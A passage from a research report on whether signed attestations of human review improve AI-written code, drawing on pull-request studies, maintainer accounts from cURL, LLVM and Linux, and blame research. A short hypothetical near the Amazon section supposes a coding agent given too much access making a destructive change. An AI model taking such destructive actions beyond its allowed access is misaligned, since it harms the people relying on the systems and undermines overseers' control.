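Much of this difference reflects size rather than closer scrutiny. Among agent pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, projects merged security changes about as often as other changes. Among those with long descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of other changes. Siddiq and colleagues did not adjust for description length when comparing agents with people.

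The lower merge rate could mean that reviewers caught more vulnerabilities, distrusted agents or disliked large changes. Researchers would have to look for vulnerabilities in the merged changes to tell whether review made the software safer.

### The missing comparison

These studies can't show whether attestations work, because the gap in faults between AI-written and human-written code depends on much more than the submitter's checking. An attestation could halve the faults in agent code, and that code could still have more faults than human code. A new model could also close the gap even if every submitter signed without reading the code.

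Most of the agent code in these studies also predates the rules. The pull requests in AIDev run to the summer of 2025, while nearly all the dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked date from 2026. The AIDev figures therefore serve best as a baseline for agent code submitted mostly without an attestation. The policy adoption study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich comes closer to the right comparison, but policies usually combine an attestation with other rules.

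A useful study would follow agent pull requests from 2026 in projects with and without an attestation, using the same agents in the same months. Suppose an attestation lowered the rate of follow-up fixes from 3.7%, the rate for agents, to 2.3%, the rate for humans. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 2,550 merged pull requests in each group, and more if pull requests in the same project tend to have similar outcomes. Few projects merge that many agent pull requests in a year, but several projects together could.

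### Review participation and later defects

Older research gives some reason to expect fewer defects where people review more. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied how software quality in the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK relates to review coverage (the share of changes that someone reviewed) and participation (how actively reviewers took part). Yang and colleagues cite this research as finding that greater participation is associated with fewer defects after release.

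The association between active review and fewer defects concerns independent reviewers, not submitters who sign attestations. It also doesn't prove that review prevented defects, since a well-run project may have both active reviewers and careful programmers. And it comes from code that people wrote, where the author had already thought through every line.

Nobody seems to have repeated this research fully for AI-written code. The closest check, by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found mixed results. Across all projects, agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. But when the researchers compared changes within the same repository and adjusted for the number of files, a pull request with ten times as many review comments and other review items had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. Time under review made no significant difference.

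Reviewers probably comment most on changes that already have problems, and some of those problems remain after review, so the second result doesn't mean that review causes bugs.

A larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), examines what happened as human review declined at one software company. It covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Developers used Cursor and Claude Code, and by the end of the study period about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

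The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rates of reverts (merged changes that developers later undo) and post-merge fixes stayed flat.

This is evidence against the view that quality collapses as soon as people read less. But automated review expanded and the models improved over the same period, and either could have made up for less careful reading, so it doesn't show that human review had been useless. Reverts and fixes also count only the problems someone noticed, and the data come from a single company with unusually generous access to AI tools.

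### The case for not reading the code

Some experienced programmers now argue that reading every line is the wrong thing to promise. Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, said in July 2026 that his strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents". He argued that reading it would take away the productivity that agents offer. He relied instead on extensive tests and quality measurements, including mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately breaks the code to see whether a test fails.

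In *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026), programmer and author Mark Seemann discusses this position and notes that Martin has since walked back his use of that setup. Seemann first wondered how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then conceded that reading was never foolproof either, since programmers misunderstand their own code and reviewers miss bugs. In his view, a process without human readers only has to be better than the human one, not perfect. He does not claim that software development has reached that point, but sees no inherent barrier to it.

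The argument is strongest for defects that a test can detect. In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs (the code does the wrong thing) and stability bugs were reported most often. Tests can expose many of these without anyone reading the code, and they can be rerun after every later change, whereas a signature covers only what the signer had checked when they signed.

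AI reviewers are also better than many human readers at finding certain bugs. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best agent in July 2026 found 71.9% of the known bugs in open-source projects, including nearly two-thirds of those that had got past any human review. People had caught half of the bugs before merging, and people and the agent together would have caught 82.1%. Human reading therefore added a substantial share, about ten percentage points, to what the agent found alone. This assumes that people read as carefully after an agent has reviewed the code, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt.

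The agent cost about $3 and took about ten minutes per change, so a project that gets only hurried human review could probably catch more bugs by adding an agent than by requiring a responsibility attestation.

### What tests and AI reviewers miss

Tests check only the cases that someone thought to include. Seemann considers missing tests the most common mistake in test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code. If an agent misunderstands a request, it can write both the wrong code and a test that confirms its misunderstanding. Mutation testing, which deliberately breaks code to see whether the tests fail, would not expose this, because the wrong test would fail as it should.

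An executable specification can help by describing the required behaviour in examples that a computer can run as tests. For instance, it might state that if a list of ten items is split into pages of five, the second page must contain items six to ten. If a person who knows the requirement writes or checks this example, the test compares the agent's code with that person's understanding of the requirement rather than the agent's.

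Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review without such a specification is circular, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself, and tested the idea in three small experiments, each with five planted bugs. In the first, Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. In the second, whose bugs broke the conventions of a particular industry, it never noticed that a function calculated interest rates by the wrong method.

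The third experiment used four AI reviewers. One bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed it in all five runs and asserted that the swapped values were correct, while Gemini caught it every time. All four reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run. The executable specifications caught every bug, but this was almost guaranteed because their author knew where the bugs were. The results show that such blind spots exist but do not measure how common they are, and newer models may have different ones.

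Yang and colleagues found related weaknesses in a much larger sample. Six leading models, acting as reviewers, opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, running code in only 8% of their actions. In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both described it as working as intended.

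Missing project knowledge helps explain why agents did worse on private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the two private repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The odds of catching maintainability problems were 2.7 times as high for people as for agents, but agents were better at finding severe bugs.

The benchmark also measures how many known bugs the agents found, but not how many false alarms they raised. The best agent made about six comments per change, and someone had to decide which were right. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. The AI suggestions they adopted also increased the code's size and complexity more than the human ones did. Developers may have ignored some good advice, but AI review still leaves them with work to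 do.

### What a signature can still add

Once good checks are in place, reading every change prevents fewer faults. In the earlier example, where one change in five was faulty and a missed fault took up ten hours, spending half an hour reading each change saved an hour on average. If an AI reviewer first finds 72% of the faults and the submitter corrects them, only 5.6 changes in 100 are still faulty. Reading each change then saves about 17 minutes, less than the half hour it takes.

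Martin's strategy makes sense under these assumptions, and a rule that everyone must read every line would be hard to justify or enforce. Reading becomes worthwhile again if each remaining fault creates at least about 18 hours of work, as a security hole or lost customer data easily could. It also becomes worthwhile if the human reader is especially good at finding the faults that the AI reviewer misses.

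A signature doesn't make a passing test more reliable, and a signed statement that the tests passed adds nothing to the platform's own record. A submitter could more usefully certify things that the tools can't establish:

| Existing check | What it can miss | What a person could certify |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | A requirement that nobody turned into a test | "I listed the cases that matter before the agent wrote the code" |
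| Executable specification | A rule that its author misunderstood | "I checked these examples against the official rule" |
| AI reviewer | Project knowledge outside the files it can see | "I asked the team that runs this service about the change" |
| AI reviewer's comments | Correct warnings that the submitter dismissed | "I rejected these two warnings for the reasons below" |

These statements are narrower than "I reviewed this code", and another person can check most of them. A maintainer can ask for the list of cases, look up the official rule or read the reasons for dismissing a warning. The signature would mainly identify whom to ask. Much of the assurance that the code was reviewed would come from the evidence, which a project could require without a signature.

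Yang and colleagues recommend having an accountable person make the final decision on consequential changes, and using fully automated review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. Their benchmark supports using more than an AI reviewer on difficult changes, but it did not test whether the person making the final decision catches more bugs when they have to sign for that decision.

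## What maintainers and reviewers report

Maintainers and reviewers know how much of their time AI-written work takes and what persuades them to look at it. They don't see whether the submitter read it before sending it. Their accounts are therefore good evidence of who bears the burden of review and how maintainers use responsibility rules, but not of how often signers did the checking they certified.

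### Nuisance contributions at LLVM

LLVM tolerated poor contributions for years without a formal rule against them. According to the commit message that introduced its AI policy, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, developers saw a growing number of "LLM-assisted nuisance contributions" during 2025. They worked out their response in a series of public discussions. One proposal was titled "start small, no slop", and a later one was titled "human in the loop", the name the policy kept.

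According to the message, every contribution now needs a human author "attesting to the value of that contribution". Like LLVM's rule on extractive contributions, this attestation is about whether the change is worth a reviewer's time. The message gives LLVM's reason for wanting an attestation, but it contains no count of nuisance contributions, so it doesn't show whether the attestation reduced them.

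### Security reports at cURL

Daniel Stenberg, a maintainer of cURL, has described the project's experience with AI in weekly letters and blog posts. The project's rule was close to an attestation of review, though it did not ask for a signature. It's FOSS quotes his warning that nobody should report a bug "unless you actually understand it - and can reproduce it". The blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties* records that cURL also threatened to ban people who wasted its time and ridicule them in public.

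The threat did not stop careless reports. In one week of December 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, counted six security reports. Two were "clearly just AI slop" (low-quality AI output), and one described a real problem. Yet AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that cURL was then preparing to publish, so maintainers could infer little from the use of AI about whether a report deserved their attention.

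Stenberg criticizes slop, but he also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. His project, curl, requires reporters to understand what they send.

cURL next removed the money. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January, in an attempt to reduce what he called "terror reporting". The project also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, to GitHub. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that fewer reports were arriving, but that it was too early to draw conclusions and that some slop had already reached the new inbox.

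In March cURL returned to HackerOne, and the reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) named the new period for its mixture of good reports and overwhelming numbers. He wrote that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI.

The rule can't explain much of this improvement, because Stenberg had already stated it while the slop was still arriving. Within a few months cURL had stopped paying for reports, changed platforms twice and started hearing from people with better AI tools, and any of these changes could explain it.

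Even as reports improved, most reporters could still be wrong. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, described a week in which cURL received seven reports and confirmed one. That is close to the share it confirmed before the wave of AI-generated reports, though one week is a small sample. Many of the recent reports turned out to be about ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. A reporter can understand and reproduce such a problem, and honestly certify having done so, but still be wrong to call it a security flaw.

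Reports were also arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate. A week later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, called this a "high volume high quality flood". Careful reports can take more of a maintainer's time than careless ones. Suppose a project gets ten reports a month. Maintainers dismiss five in half an hour each and spend three hours on each of the others, for a total of 17.5 hours. If the project then gets 20 reports that each need three hours, the total is 60 hours. The project learns of more real problems, but a rule that made every reporter careful would not have reduced its maintainers' workload.

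Stenberg wrote in another post that by October, hallucinated reports had largely disappeared, but accurate ones were often hundreds of lines long and repetitive (cited in Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026, *AI Slop and the Software Commons*). He doesn't call such reports slop, because the problems are real, but Baltes, Cheong and Treude apply the word to the padding, which adds work without helping anyone assess the finding. cURL changed its procedure again that month and asked people to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker, where more volunteers can help assess them.

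Different people using the same AI tools reported the same bugs to the Linux kernel's security list. By May 2026, these duplicates had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable", in Linus Torvalds's words. A reporter could check a finding thoroughly and certify it without learning that others had already sent it.

### Rules as grounds for quick refusal

Maintainers often reject suspect contributions within hours. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose title or label marked them as AI slop. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, dating from July 2024 to July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to more than 320 in each of May, June and July.

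Projects merged only 11 of these pull requests. Half of those that projects closed without merging were closed within about six hours. The researchers read the discussions and recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each one, sometimes noting several reasons. These were the most common, along with one that bears directly on checking:

| Maintainers' reason | All repositories | Without the two largest sources |
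|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| No apparent value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |

Two repositories, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, supplied 42% of the pull requests and most of the unexplained refusals. By the paper's counts, about a quarter of all refusals were unexplained, and about a tenth were unexplained outside those two projects, although its summary describes most refusals as unexplained.

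Raskin and colleagues give examples of pull requests that maintainers refused under AI policies. The contributors had submitted them automatically, failed to disclose AI use, let AI write the description, or used AI for a first contribution or in a project that bans it. Maintainers can often recognise such breaches without reading the code closely. A policy lets them refuse a change without proving that the code is wrong, which may be its main practical benefit to them.

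Some projects require evidence of testing. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that closes pull requests whose description lacks proof of testing. The bot's message says that people who did test their change can add a screenshot or video. This gives careful contributors a second chance, although an agent can also produce a screenshot.

Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in only 13.9% of these pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Maintainers who applied a stricter standard only after a disclosure would have missed most of this work.

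These figures can't show how maintainers treat AI-written work in general, because the search found only changes that someone had marked as slop. It missed projects that use other words or close such changes without a label. Maintainers may also sometimes mistake a beginner's work for an AI's. Raskin and colleagues are somewhat reassured that only 4.1% of authors protested, but a person who sends one patch and never returns wouldn't protest, whether or not an AI wrote it.

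Counting refusals before and after a project adopts an attestation would not show how many more contributors check their changes. Suppose contributors did not read 40 of the 100 changes they signed, and 15 of those 40 look careless enough for a maintainer to label them slop. If contributors learn to have their agents tidy the description and attach test results, the maintainer might label only five as slop and would report a great improvement, even though contributors still had not read 40 of the changes.

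### What earns a reviewer's attention

Reviewers themselves say that they look for more than a promise. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, whom they found through repositories with agent pull requests, other mature open-source projects and LinkedIn. Most had relevant experience, since 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. They could choose several conditions that they apply before starting a detailed review:

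| Condition before reviewing AI-authored work | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Tests pass first | 66.5% |
| Clear description or intent | 56.9% |
| Evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| Explicit statement of ownership | 32.2% |
| Same criteria whoever wrote the code | 19.2% |

An ownership statement mattered to about half as many reviewers as passing tests did. Among signs of ownership, more reviewers chose evidence that someone would maintain the code than a statement that the contributor owned it. One respondent wrote, "I now ask who will own the change after merge."

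Reviewers wanted a limited scope, further testing, a responsive contributor, a rationale that fits the project, and someone who will answer for the code after the merge. A contributor who signs a pull request could at most promise the last of these. When respondents explained how their communication had changed, 60.0% of the substantive answers concerned validation and 28.7% concerned human ownership. Some reviewers in the ownership group ask for something like an attestation; one asks submitters to confirm that they understand the change and will maintain it.

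When asked separately about newcomers, most respondents rated the following as highly or extremely influential: a professional response to initial feedback (82.4%), testing evidence beyond "it works for me" (81.2%) and an appropriate scope (77.8%). Only 21.3% gave that rating to a stated intention to contribute more or become a maintainer, which suggests that reviewers give little weight to promises that take no effort to make.

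Rahman and colleagues interpret this with signalling theory, in which a signal is informative only if it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it signals. Suppose that 60% of submitters check their code, and that 90% of those who check and 80% of those who don't are willing to sign a statement. A signature then raises the chance that a submitter checked from 60% to only 63%. If 90% of those who check but only 30% of those who don't can answer a question about the code, a good answer raises that chance from 60% to 82%. If every submitter signs because the form requires it, the signature gives no information about who checked.

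Even when the tests passed, only 19.7% of respondents were likely to accept an AI-generated refactoring without further explanation, compared with 52.3% for a human-written one. The true difference may be smaller, because respondents always answered the question about human work first and the question about AI work put more emphasis on explanation. The result still suggests that reviewers want someone to explain why a change is safe.

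Reviewers may describe themselves as more lenient than they are when they have many submissions to handle. In the survey, 55.6% of respondents said they would ask newcomers who appeared to have sent AI work without engaging with the project to demonstrate their understanding before review, and only 12.6% said they would close work that looked like unmodified AI output. The maintainers in the study of slop labels usually closed such work within hours. The two groups considered different submissions, and only the maintainers were handling real ones. The survey paper acknowledges that respondents may have given answers that sounded fair.

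### Remedies that maintainers favour

Repository data from Afroz and colleagues show that the rise in submissions hurt one-time contributors most, although they accounted for little of it. In 2025, their merge rate was 18.18% below the estimated trend, compared with 3.45% below for people who contributed more than once. The 294 projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than expected, and only about 25 of those came from one-time contributors.

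This complicates the common complaint about strangers who send one patch and disappear. But someone who sends a project five careless patches in a week counts as a repeat contributor, so some of the other 495 may also have come from strangers. The lower merge rate doesn't measure how many people skipped their checks, because maintainers may have become quicker to refuse newcomers' work. The study did not identify who used AI, and other changes on GitHub in 2025 could also have affected the results.

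Afroz and colleagues also interviewed 11 maintainers about their responses to AI-generated work. They identified 11 strategies and asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one:

| Strategy | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Tighten automated tests and other checks | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs, without review | 71% |
| Verify that contributors understand their work | 67% |
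| Require disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Require a verified identity or an endorsement | 39% |
| Share the sorting of submissions among more people | 34% |

No strategy on the full list is simply to have contributors sign that they reviewed the code. The closest one requires them to show that they understand the change, for example by explaining it. The most popular strategies reuse projects' existing tests and standards, and the least popular require more work from volunteers. One interviewee described the approach that takes the least effort: "If it looks like it is AI-generated, we will just close the PR."

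This approach has a drawback that maintainers may not notice for years, because regular contributors start out as newcomers. Mentors also said that a beginner's mistakes used to show them what that person had misunderstood, so they could help. AI-written patches hide those misunderstandings, and a certificate doesn't reveal them. One mentor felt that volunteers were now doing "free work for robots to validate their code", and another said their organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years.

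Afroz and colleagues suggest asking questions that are easy for a newcomer who has engaged with the project and hard for someone sending patches in bulk. Maintainers might ask, for example, which alternatives the contributor considered or what failed. The researchers leave open how soon agents will learn to answer these questions, so a project that relied on the questions would have to keep testing whether they still separate the two groups.

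### Review burden in developers' own words

In September 2025, Baltes, Cheong and Treude collected 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News for *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026). Many developers said they should be personally responsible for the AI-written code they submit. One wrote, "It's not AI's code, it's my code." Some employers had made this a rule, so the person who opens a pull request can't blame the AI for faults in the code.

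The posts also describe people who did not meet this norm. One reviewer asked submitters whether they knew what their code did, found that they didn't, and refused the pull request. Another described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". In the first case, the norm established that submitters should know what their code did, but the reviewer's question exposed the problem before the merge.

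One team of six received 30 pull requests a day, or five per reviewer. At 40 minutes per pull request, each reviewer would spend more than three hours a day on review. Developers proposed remedies that reduce this load directly, such as limiting pull requests to 500 lines, having authors review their own changes first, and having them explain the code in live walkthroughs.

The posts can't show how common these problems are. The researchers searched for "AI slop", a phrase that people happy with AI-written code have little reason to use, and they excluded one discussion because it focused on successful uses of AI. They also collected the posts before most projects had written an AI policy, so the complaints mostly describe projects without a formal attestation.

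In their later article on the software commons, Baltes and colleagues propose a form based on some of these remedies. Contributors would commit to specific claims by stating which AI tools they used, which parts they checked by hand, and how they verified the result. Reviewers could ask for a walkthrough if something seemed doubtful. Since nobody can verify that a contributor has disclosed all AI use, the researchers would ask for the same evidence with every contribution. They also want projects to measure review effort, rework and defects before and after adopting such rules, which would provide evidence that maintainers' accounts lack.

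### How well developers understand what they merge

Surveys of company developers come closest to an admission that people approve AI-written code they don't fully understand. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, November 2026) reported on a survey by the publication LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

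Some of the other 74% may have been fairly confident, and others may have rejected the changes that puzzled them, so they did not all admit to merging code they didn't understand. But many of them could not sincerely sign a statement that they understand AI-written code as well as a colleague's.

In the same survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. At a company without such standards, two engineers could truthfully sign the same statement of review after doing very different amounts of work.

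Other industry surveys have similar findings but add little precision. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran one for Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of software failures. It found that AI had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) covers another study, which found that verification had not kept pace with the use of AI. A team that ships AI-written code may still have checked all of it.

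Developers also seem to judge their own AI-written code more kindly than other people's. In a survey of open-source developers, *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found significant concern about the quality and maintenance of other people's AI-generated code, with an average rating of 3.9. Their concern about their own AI-generated code averaged 3.1, not significantly different from neutral. They also expected other people's AI code to add more maintenance work than their own. Respondents generally agreed that the human contributor remains responsible.

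Some of this difference may be justified, because people know what they checked in their own work and can only guess what a stranger checked. But most developers can't be more careful than the typical developer. If submitters overrate their own checking, many will sincerely sign for code that a reviewer would find inadequate.

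## Who bears the blame when a certification is false

A statement of review can be false because the signer lied or because they overestimated how well they had checked the code. In either case, the person who has to repair the code may not be the one who takes the blame. Critics of human-oversight rules argue that blame tends to fall on whoever was working most closely with the machine, even if that person could have done little to prevent the failure.

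### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to an operator who absorbs blame and so protects the technology. According to Elish, automation spreads control among designers, managers, regulators and operators, while formal responsibility stays with the operator. After an accident, journalists and investigators focus on what the operator did last and pay less attention to the people who limited the operator's choices.

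One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on wrongly indicated too much water. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

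In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who responded wrongly and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American news outlets led with the pilots' mistakes. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does. A rule that makes submitters take full responsibility for AI-written code assigns responsibility in the same way.

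A third accident, closer to today's AI systems, happened in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over, was looking down. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber.

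Operators don't always take the blame, as Elish shows with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer, not the technicians. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the publicity came after months of inquiry. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She chose famous accidents to illustrate her concept, so they can't show how often operators take blame they don't deserve.

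Most programmers have far more control than the Air France pilots, who had less than five minutes to react. A volunteer can spend a week on a patch, run it, ask for help or decide not to send it. If they sign it unread, it is fair to blame them, because they could have read it. An employee who must approve thirty agent-written changes a day is much closer to being a moral crumple zone.

### Green's case against oversight rules

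In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. The policies depend on overseers being able to tell when the algorithm is wrong. Green argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption, because people often follow bad recommendations and also override good ones.

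This premise is only partly true for AI-written code. The experiments on automation bias support it, but programmers can run tests, and in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, people had caught half of the known bugs before merging. Careful readers can find some faults, but it is much less certain that requiring a signature will lead someone to find them.

Green then argues that, because the oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives people a false sense of security and makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. This depends on whether an organisation would otherwise refuse to use them. Open-source contributors will use AI whatever a project's policy is, so an attestation probably does little to encourage them. But a bank that would normally keep coding agents away from its payment system might allow them because an engineer signs every change. If the engineers catch few faults, the attestation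 has made the bank less safe.

When an algorithm causes harm, the agency that bought it and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifting suspect. The police chief blamed poor investigative work. The investigators deserved criticism, but blaming them alone leaves out the officials who chose to rely on the software.

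Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, then seek public approval before adopting the algorithm. He does not propose removing people from these decisions. A software company could similarly test its engineers' reviews by planting faults in agent-written changes and measuring how many they catch. If they caught one in ten, the company would know that their signatures offered little protection.

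### The value of someone who answers

Supporters of attestations can accept much of this and still want a named person responsible for every change. CloudNativePG, a database project covered in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, states in its policy that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer. Having someone who can explain and maintain a change can save work even if it prevents no faults.

Suppose a project finds ten faults a month in merged code. Someone who understands the change can fix each fault in two hours, but a maintainer working it out from scratch needs five. If the signers fix their own faults, maintainers spend 50 fewer hours a month, and the project as a whole saves 30. If half of the signers have disappeared or never understood their code, both savings are halved.

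The benefit therefore depends partly on review. A signature on unread code gives maintainers someone to contact, but that person may only be able to pass the maintainers' questions to an agent. Elish also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way. She objects to making people responsible for things they don't control.

### How observers divide blame

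Experiments suggest that people blame the human more, at least when both the human and the machine make mistakes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

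The usual case for attestations is the one in which both fail, when the agent writes a bug and the submitter signs without noticing it. If the result carries over to software, the submitter would get most of the blame for the agent's bug.

People may also be blamed more if they ignored a correct warning. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. A submitter who dismisses an AI reviewer's accurate comment could face a similar reaction.

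Neither experiment tested whether a signature affects blame. Researchers could describe the same bug and the same amount of checking to two groups, and tell only one of them that the submitter had signed a statement of review. Any difference in blame would then come from the statement. Participants in both experiments also judged imaginary cases and had nothing at stake, whereas a maintainer may know the submitter and want to keep them as a contributor.

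### The undisclosed patch in Linux 6.15

In the best-documented Linux case, the statement of review was true. In June 2025, Sasha Levin told a conference that a language model had written all of a patch credited to him, including the description of the change. He had reviewed and tested the patch, and it was already part of Linux 6.15. Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted it, learned from a report of the talk, *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025), that a model had written it.

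The patch replaced a lookup table in the kernel's tracing code with a standard version. The model dropped `__read_mostly`, a marker that groups rarely changed data together in memory to speed up access. Levin missed the omission, although he had written the standard version. Rostedt missed it because he thought Levin had written the patch and wouldn't have removed the marker without mentioning it. In a comment on Corbet's article, Rostedt wrote that he would have looked more closely if he had known a model generated the code.

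This is direct, though limited, evidence that a trusted name can make an independent reviewer less careful. Rostedt already knew about the mistake when he described what he would have done, and Levin's reputation probably reassured him more than the sign-off line, which every patch has. Disclosure might have helped here even though the submitter had checked the code.

The consequences were small. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* calls the omission a performance regression, but one of Corbet's readers argued that it would make little difference and might even be an improvement. Levin pointed out that developers had submitted patches from older automated tools for more than a decade without a special tag. Rostedt answered that they normally named the tool in the description, and that he also included the script he had used. He called the missing marker "a red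 herring" and said the real issue was transparency.

Levin had signed off on the patch and Rostedt had approved it. Levin drew some public criticism, but neither faced much consequence beyond that. According to Tom's Hardware, Torvalds acknowledged that the patch had not been properly reviewed, partly because it had no AI label. The kernel's disclosure rules then changed twice, but the sign-off Levin had used stayed the same.

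### Senior sign-off at Amazon

Amazon reportedly responded to outages by adding a second signature. In early March 2026, its shop and app failed for almost six hours, and customers could not buy anything. Amazon officially blamed a faulty software update, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. On 10 March, the company held a mandatory meeting about this and other recent incidents.

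The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note reported a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected many systems. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and described safeguards for new uses of AI as not yet fully established. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

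Amazon had given a different account of two earlier incidents at its cloud division in December 2025. According to the software company Tessl, it called them "user error, not AI error" and said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that Amazon also described the incidents as extremely limited and said one affected a single service in parts of mainland China.

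Amazon's explanation and the briefing note could both be right, because they cover different incidents. In a single incident, an employee could also give an agent too much access, the agent could make a destructive change, and the company could lack a control that would have stopped it. Calling this "user error" names only the employee's mistake and omits the other two causes, much as news reports did in Elish's examples. The immediate harm from the March outages fell on customers and Amazon, but the public accounts do not establish who signed or approved the changes behind the outages, so we cannot judge whether those people could have prevented them.

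Unlike an ordinary attestation, the reported rule requires an independent reviewer to sign. This could catch more faults, since a senior engineer may know how a change will affect other systems. It could also make that engineer answerable for code that a colleague asked an agent to write. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer argued in June that human review of AI decisions breaks down under repetition because people are inconsistent. The same objection would apply to senior engineers who approve AI-assisted changes all day.

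It is unclear whether the sign-off rule is still in force. In October, Amazon published a revised guideline for its software engineers. The guideline's main principle, according to Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, is to judge the outcome of the work, not the choice of tools.

### Bans and other penalties

Open-source projects mostly reserve bans for blatant or repeated offences. The data-analysis library pandas may ban users who repeatedly break its guidelines, and Python's developers may block people who keep sending unproductive AI-generated work. cURL's rule is harsher: "We ban users immediately who submit made up fake reports." *To Ban or not to Ban?* collected these rules but did not measure how often projects enforce them.

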